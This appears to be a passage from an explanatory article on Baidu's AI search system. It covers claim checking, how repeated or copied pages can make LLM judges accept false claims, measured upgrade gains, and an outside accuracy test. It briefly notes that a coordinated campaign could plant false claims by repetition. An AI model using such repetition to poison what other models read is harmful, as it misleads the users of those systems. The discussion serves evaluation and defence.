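SourceBench's total lets high scores offset an invented author, but under Baidu's rule one zero removes the page. Baidu's rule is much safer for choosing what a model reads, but it can wrongly remove detailed pages. If the checker can corroborate 95% of true claims, and its errors are independent, an accurate page with five relevant claims passes 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and one with 20 passes only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A vague page has fewer chances to fail. An unresolved claim also counts as a failure, so the first accurate report of an event may fail because nobody else has confirmed it yet.

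Checking every candidate page also takes many searches, and Zhong and colleagues don't report the cost or the delay.

### Pages that confirm one another

The checker can still accept a false claim if enough pages repeat it. Zhong and colleagues describe a query about what Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese adviser on university admissions, thinks of Wuyi University. Many pages attribute similar opinions to him, but none leads to a statement he verifiably made. The system treated their agreement as confirmation and kept the claim, a weakness the $14 campaign could also exploit.

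Many AI answers seem to cite several pages that share one original source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, found this in 33.2% of 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by Baidu's competitor Tencent. All 256 answers had already passed a correctness check, so the figure measures how often support looks stronger than it is, not how often this leads to mistakes.

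Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested how repetition affects LLM judges, using 80 false claims about invented people. With one news report as evidence, the small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims. With three identical copies from different outlets, it accepted 71%. The rate for phi4, another small model, rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose only from 64% to 76%, which could be chance. With a note that the copies came from one wire story, Gemini accepted none of the claims, but it accepted all of them when the three reports were worded differently and had no such note.

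A partial remedy is to group reports that derive from one another and show the judge only one from each group. In a test on real articles with inserted claims, this lowered phi4's acceptance of copied false claims from around 60% to 9%, and of reworded ones to 14%. Acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points. The method does not solve the problem of false claims from outlets that coordinate without copying each other.

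Baidu's system merges repeated information from different pages, but only after the trust tests. Merging the claim checker's evidence in the same way might have exposed the false quotations, if the pages shared enough wording or detail to reveal a common origin.

### What the upgrades changed

Zhong and colleagues tested each upgrade against the version it replaced. An LLM judge scored the pages supplied to the answering model, and then the answers. People also compared pairs of answers without knowing which version had produced each one. The net gain is the share of these comparisons the new version won minus the share it lost. If it wins 12 of 100 comparisons, loses 8 and ties 80, the net gain is 4%.

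| Stage | Upgrade | Acceptable pages, in percentage points | Answers that pass, in percentage points | Human net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer support | Ranking by contribution to the answer | +3.7 | +4.8 | +2.0% |
| Trust | Field and producer added to site level | +2.9 | +5.2 | +2.7% |
| Trust | Content time instead of publication date | +2.1 | +4.1 | +3.5% |
| Trust | Expiry date for each query instead of fixed rules | +3.4 | +3.0 | +2.4% |
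| Trust | Claim checking, where there was none | +2.4 | +3.9 | +4.2% |
| Organisation | Extracting useful passages, where nothing did so before | +5.4 | +4.1 | +8.9% |
| Organisation | Combining information from distant passages | +2.9 | +2.2 | +2.0% |
| Organisation | Merging and ordering text from several pages | +4.3 | +1.8 | +1.0% |
| Organisation | One model for extraction and ordering | +2.2 | +1.5 | +2.8% |
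| Feedback | Learning from judged answers instead of clicks | +1.6 | +4.2 | +4.8% |

All four trust upgrades helped, and people noticed claim checking most. The largest gain in the table, though, came from cutting pages down to the passages that help answer the question, which has little to do with trust. The gains can't be added together because each has its own baseline, and Zhong and colleagues report no comparison between the system with all its trust tests and the same system with none.

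The ranker for answer support is a larger language model than the one it replaced. Baidu trained it to prefer pages that supply part of an answer, or facts from which an answer can be derived, over pages that only match the topic. To keep the ranker fast, the system compresses each page in advance into a short internal representation. Because users rarely reveal which page made an answer good or bad, Baidu instead uses language models in the feedback stage to judge each answer and estimate each page's contribution on a scale from 0 to 4.

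The page scores are weak evidence that the trust tests work. The LLM judge marks a page down for an unsuitable source, expired information or factual errors, so the system scores higher for filtering by much the same criteria. The measure is also the share of returned pages that are acceptable, so a filter could improve it even while removing many good pages along with the bad ones.

The human comparisons are better evidence because they measure the answers directly. But the graders judged which answer served the user better, and they may have missed an outdated fact in a fluent answer. The LLM judge and the graders also agreed only loosely about which upgrades mattered, with a correlation of 0.36 across the ten rows. Baidu evaluated its own product and did not publish the number of queries, the number of graders or the system's starting scores. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether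 a net gain of 2.4% is real or due to chance.

An outside test of Baidu from January to March 2026 had less favorable results, although it predated the paper and may not cover all the upgrades. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs. Baidu's AI Overview was right 73.8% of the time when it gave a definite answer, but it gave none to about a fifth of the questions, so it was right on 58.4% overall. A simulated user who took the first definite answer in Baidu's ordinary search results was right on 71.8%.

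The comparison favours ordinary search in one respect, because the search user could move down the list of results until a page gave a clear answer. A language model derived the answer key from passages in a dataset published in 2023, so an up-to-date answer could be marked wrong if the facts had since changed.

All three AI Overviews tested, from Baidu, Bing and Sogou, did much worse when the correct answer was "no". They were right on over 82% of the "yes" questions they answered definitely, but on fewer than 60% of the "no" questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that pages supporting a statement may be easier to find than pages contradicting it. If so, a checker that searches for evidence on each claim will also confirm a false claim more easily than it refutes one.
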